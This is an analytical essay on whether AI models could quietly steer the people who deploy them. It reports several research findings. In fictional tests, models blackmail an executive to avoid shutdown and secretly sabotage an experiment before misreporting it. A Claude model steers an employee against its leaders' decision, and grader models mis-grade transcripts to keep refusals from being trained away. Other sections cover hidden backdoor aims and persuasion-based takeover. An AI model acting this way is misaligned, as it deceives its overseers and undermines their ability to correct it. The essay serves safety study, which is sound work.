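*The Quiet Bundling* describes a class that used Claude Code to build a "council" of models from five companies. The models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own, and then a chairman model combines everything into a final answer. Claude Code kept making Claude the chairman. The class found this funny, and it may have been a harmless default, but it gave Claude the final say on every question the council discussed.

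The website Amplifying recorded 2,073 choices that Claude Code made about which tools to use in building software. It often wrote its own tool, but when it picked an existing product, it tended to pick the same one. Stripe made up 91 percent of its picks for handling payments, and GitHub Actions made up 94 percent of its picks for automatically testing and releasing code. These may just be good products, but a flaw in one of them would affect many companies at once, and a better rival might never be considered.

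Suppose ten teams in a company each use the same model to choose between two methods, and each follows the model's preference 86 percent of the time, as the analysts did. The chance that all ten choose the model's preferred method is 0.86¹⁰, or about 22 percent. If each team flipped a coin instead, the chance that all ten would choose the same method would be 2 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.2 percent. The chance that at least eight teams choose the same method is about 85 percent with the model and 11 percent with coins.

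This calculation assumes that the teams decide independently once they know the model's preference. Teams that talk to each other would probably agree more often, with or without a model. Comparing them with coin flips also exaggerates the contrast, because experts already have preferences. If 70 percent of them would choose the first method anyway, ten teams would be unanimous about 3 percent of the time without any model. The 86 percent is also an average. If teams followed the model 96 percent of the time on half of their decisions and 76 percent on the other half, all ten would choose the model's preferred method about 36 percent of the time.

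A manager who consults ten teams may therefore get something closer to one opinion than ten. Human advisers are biased too, but ten consultants from different firms are less likely to share the same bias.

For this first case, the second premise is well supported, and the fourth is the weakest. A fixed preference is easy to find if anyone looks for it. A deployer can give the model the same choice 20 times, which it can't do with a human adviser. If the model had no preference between two options, it would pick the same one at least 17 times in only about 0.3 percent of such tests. Someone still has to think of testing that choice and judge whether the preference is a bad one.

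### An aim that somebody put there

The researchers gave the analysts' agent a hidden aim, and none of the analysts suspected it. A dishonest employee could similarly make a purchasing agent secretly favour a friend's firm. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns of a much larger version, in which AI systems with hard-to-detect "secret loyalties" help a small group seize power.

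In this case the second premise requires only that the model follow somebody's instructions. Grok's outbursts about South Africa in May 2025 are a real example, if xAI is right that an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions caused them. Users noticed the outbursts at once, but a slight slant in answers to questions about South Africa would have been much harder to spot.

Companies have defences against dishonest insiders, such as recording every change and requiring a second person to approve it. These should work fairly well for instructions given to a model, which anyone with access can read. An aim trained into a model is harder to find, because nobody can read it off the model's billions of numbers. Anthropic judges the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment in its models to be low, but it is assessing its own defences, and its judgement is weak evidence about the risk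 to deployers who download a model from somewhere else.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

*Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in June 2025, is the best-known evidence that a model might act against its deployer without being told to. Models worked as email agents for fictional companies. In one scenario, the model read that an executive was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. It could then threaten to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

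Most of the leading models did so. Fortune (2025) gives rates of 96 percent for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80 percent for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79 percent for DeepSeek-R1. In another, deliberately extreme scenario, models could let the executive die by cancelling an emergency alert.

These rates don't estimate how often models blackmail people at work, because the researchers put the affair and the shutdown into a handful of emails and left the model almost no other way to prevent the shutdown. Many models may also have realised that the story was invented. In a version where Claude Opus 4 first considered whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the executive 55 percent of the time when it concluded that the situation was real, and 7 percent when it concluded that it was in a test. So recognising the test doesn't explain the blackmail, and may have made it less common.

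The scenarios support the second premise, since the models acted against the people they worked for without being told to. They don't support the fourth, because an executive who receives a blackmail threat will notice it.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that the cause was Claude 4's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats and so hadn't taught the model how to behave as an agent with access to tools. Claude therefore relied on what it had learned from ordinary text, treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story, and acted as an AI in such a story would. Consistent with this, it behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

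They then tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22 percent of runs on average across three tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15 percent. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent. A far smaller set of conversations, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice, worked just as well. This is encouraging because those conversations looked nothing like the tests, so the model must have learned something more general than how to pass them.

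According to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on these tests. A perfect score can be misleading. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the tests, and Kutasov and colleagues report that it rarely blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Opus 4.5 did. Lynch and colleagues describe later work in which researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test. Its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 percent, so some of its good behaviour depended on recognising the test. Anthropic had trained only one other released model, Haiku 4.5, on such scenarios, so the result may not apply to the rest.

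### Quieter ways of disobeying

Lynch and colleagues' 2026 tests bear more directly on the worry about undetected influence. In one scenario, a model worked as a research agent on an experiment it had objected to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of those. One other model acted secretly in a single run, and ten never did in 200 runs. Several of the other models interfered fairly often but told the team.

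Another scenario is the most direct example of a model using persuasion against its deployer. Claude Opus 4.5 was working at a fictional version of Anthropic and found evidence that the company was about to publish a misleading safety result. It raised this with its superiors, who told it to drop the matter. Later it turned to a frightened junior employee, gave her evidence she wouldn't have found alone, reminded her what was at stake, and helped her word a message to people outside the company. It also told her more than once that she might lose her job and that it wouldn't ask her to take the risk.

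Claude was steering an employee towards something the company's leaders had ruled out, although each of these steps looks reasonable by itself and some readers will sympathise with the model. Another model played the employee, so the scenario shows that Claude tried to influence her, but not that it would have succeeded with a person. Lynch and colleagues give no rate for this behaviour, because they had no reliable way to score it automatically.

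The researchers were looking for failures and adjusted the scenarios until some model misbehaved. The results, from 20 runs per model, show that a behaviour can happen but are a poor basis for ranking models. In 12 of its 20 runs of the sabotage scenario, Gemini also mentioned that it might be in a test, more often than any other model.

Real cases are rarer and simpler. In the AISI incident, an agent invented several people to press a software maintainer into accepting its code. Lynch and colleagues mention another agent that published a personal attack on a maintainer after he rejected its code, to make him reverse the decision. Each agent was pursuing a task that a person had the authority to block, and neither needed a secret plan or a wish to survive. An agent that pursues its task too persistently already has an aim that differs from its supervisor's.

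### Whether anyone would notice

Both maintainers knew that someone was putting pressure on them. People are much worse at noticing bad advice when they have nothing to compare it with. The Decoder describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models bargained for people. Those represented by Haiku, a smaller model, got clearly worse prices than those represented by Opus, but the two groups rated the fairness of their deals almost identically (4.06 and 4.05). Of the 28 people who had used both models, 17 preferred the deals Opus got them, which could easily be due to chance.

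*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people will have every reason to trust a very capable model, because its advice will usually be good. The paper therefore rejects the usual picture of a persuader as a salesman talking someone round. The outcome depends on whether people notice the one piece of advice that is off and care enough to look into it. This argument is plausible, and it fits the quiz experiment, in which people grew warier of Claude as it kept misleading them.

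Deployers can have a second model check the first, but Lynch and colleagues found that the second model's grades can depend on how they will be used. The researchers asked models to grade transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The correct grade was "non-compliant", and the researchers told the graders that the company would use transcripts with this grade to train the refusals away. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong grade 86 percent of the time. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that the wrong grade would weaken the refusals, it gave the wrong grade only 17 percent of the time.

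The researchers chose refusals that Claude models tend to approve of, so the much lower rates for other companies' models (1 to 14 percent) don't show that those models are generally more reliable graders. A stricter definition of "non-compliant" reduced Mythos Preview's wrong grades to 7 percent, mainly because it then usually declined to give a grade. This is much better for the deployer, who can see a missing grade and ask why.

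Specific questions also helped in the sabotage scenario. Gemini reported that the experiment had gone well, but it admitted what it had done when the project lead asked whether the run had used the approved settings and whether the report left out any changes. Such questions are a useful but limited check, because a model determined to deceive could have lied again.

### The weakest premise

The second of the four premises is the weakest if the worry is about a model with a lasting aim of its own. The models in these tests acted against their supervisors in situations that researchers had designed to provoke them, and the same model often behaved differently from one run to the next. To influence a deployer over months, a model would have to pursue the same aim across many separate conversations, and none of these tests found a model doing so.

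Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has discovered. It bases this on four weaker conclusions, drawn from its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training it used, and tests of the finished models. Several weak reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't all fail for the same cause. Models that recognise tests could undermine at least two of these reasons, the experience with earlier models and the tests of the finished ones. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its assessment, along with the possibility that its models are better at acting covertly than it believes.

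There is therefore little evidence for the second premise, and the evidence against it is getting harder to interpret as models get better at recognising tests.

### Persuasion and loss of control

Some writers worry about a more extreme outcome, in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down AI systems. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, a December essay from the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) argues that persuasion is a key ability in many of the earliest and most likely routes to an AI takeover. Linch complains that people in AI safety mostly treat persuasion as one of many things to keep track of.

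Linch doesn't think current models are that persuasive, and in October gave more weight to the lack of visible effects in the world than to the laboratory results. But Linch argues that models could soon exceed the best human persuaders, and that this wouldn't require irresistible words or anything like hypnosis. One of Linch's examples is changing what people think others will do. A general who wrongly believes that all the other generals support a coup may join it, and if enough generals believe this, it becomes true.

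The argument depends on timing. An AI system that can't yet run laboratories, factories or armies has to persuade people to act for it. Persuasion matters less if AI systems can do more of this work themselves. Linch wrote most of the essay before the latest reports on how fast AI is speeding up AI research, and now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to come before fully automated AI research. Linch still considers the argument broadly right, but now leans towards a pause in AI development as the greater priority.

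Tadepalli doubts that models are as persuasive outside the laboratory as in it. Participants in experiments have agreed to listen and treat the model as a trustworthy source, whereas a political canvasser first has to get people to listen. This is a good explanation of why political chatbots achieved so little in the midterms. It is much less reassuring about deployers, who pay for the model and have asked for its advice. Tadepalli limits his claim to political and social media persuasion, so it doesn't imply that a model advising a company would have as little effect.

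He also suspects that people who take part in experiments don't hold their opinions very strongly. That objection applies to deployers, since an engineer may have firm views about her own system and so be harder to persuade. But she lacks that protection on matters where she has no view, as seems to have been the case for many of the analysts.

Both writers mostly picture a persuader who changes people's minds. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that this is often unnecessary, because the easiest way to get someone to do something is to find an action that really benefits them as well as you, and show them the evidence. He thinks a sufficiently intelligent model could be superhuman at this without any manipulation, so AI could become at least as persuasive as honest methods allow.

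His main example is Lyndon Johnson, who became the Democratic leader in the US Senate when the post had almost no formal power. Johnson learned what each senator wanted and arranged trades among them. He treated all 203 committee seats as tradable, so that senators got seats they valued more and owed him for it. Many of them disliked and distrusted him, but this made little difference. An AI system could look for such trades among far more people, and every trade would bring it more information and influence to use in finding the next.

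Each person can gain from making a deal even if everyone is worse off when they all make it. Suppose a company has 40 departments, and each would save £10,000 by giving a model access to its records. Each grant of access also makes the model a little more powerful, which costs every department £500 in added risk. A department gains £9,500 from its own grant, so every department grants access. Each department then bears £500 in risk for every one of the 40 grants, or £20,000 in total, and ends up £10,000 worse off than if nobody had granted access.

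A company can solve this with a rule, because someone has authority over all 40 departments. Separate companies or countries often have nobody with authority over all of them. Binder considers whether competition between AI systems would help, since they would have to offer people better terms, but fears that a small lead could grow until one system wins everything.

Binder's argument shows that honesty isn't enough to make a persuasive model safe. A fact-checker would find nothing wrong with such a model's claims, and a warden looking for manipulation would find none. But the argument still depends on the model seeking power for itself or for somebody else, so it strengthens the first premise but not the second.

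### Thresholds and rules

Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its safety framework in September 2025. The framework sets critical capability levels, thresholds at which a model could do severe harm without extra safeguards. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings. Google DeepMind (2026) still called this threshold "exploratory" in March 2026. Akbulut and colleagues' experiments on Gemini are part of the effort to test for it.

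Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April 2026, keeps the manipulation threshold and lists it under misuse, next to weapons and cyber attacks. A model that manipulated its own deployer without human misuse would belong in a separate chapter on misalignment, which has a level for stealth and situational awareness. A test for the manipulation threshold could still show how well a model can influence people, but the framework doesn't treat the deployer as the likely victim.

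The new version also introduced lower "tracked" levels as an earlier warning. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+*, reports that these sit below the thresholds for weapons and misalignment, so manipulation doesn't seem to have a tracked level. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, welcomes the tracked levels but objects that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

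OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The revised framework limits its main categories to severe harms that are new, measurable, and either sudden or impossible to undo. Political persuasion fits these criteria poorly because it usually works slowly and opponents can answer it. The decision is easier to defend for persuasion aimed at voters than for persuasion aimed at a model's deployer. The framework lists undermining safeguards as a subject for further research. That would cover some of what a model might do to its deployer, but it doesn't measure how well the model can persuade people.

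Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, if this seriously impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The distortion can be the objective or just the effect, so a regulator doesn't always have to prove intent. A second ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

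The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to addressing the worry about deployers. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess four kinds of large-scale risk, including harmful manipulation and loss of control. The code mentions decision-makers in high-stakes positions as possible targets of manipulation. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce such risks whether or not they sign.

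An agent would probably not break the ban on manipulation by honestly arguing for one of two defensible methods, even if it made the same argument to every team in the company. Binder's dealmaker probably wouldn't break it either, as long as its offers were as good as it claimed.
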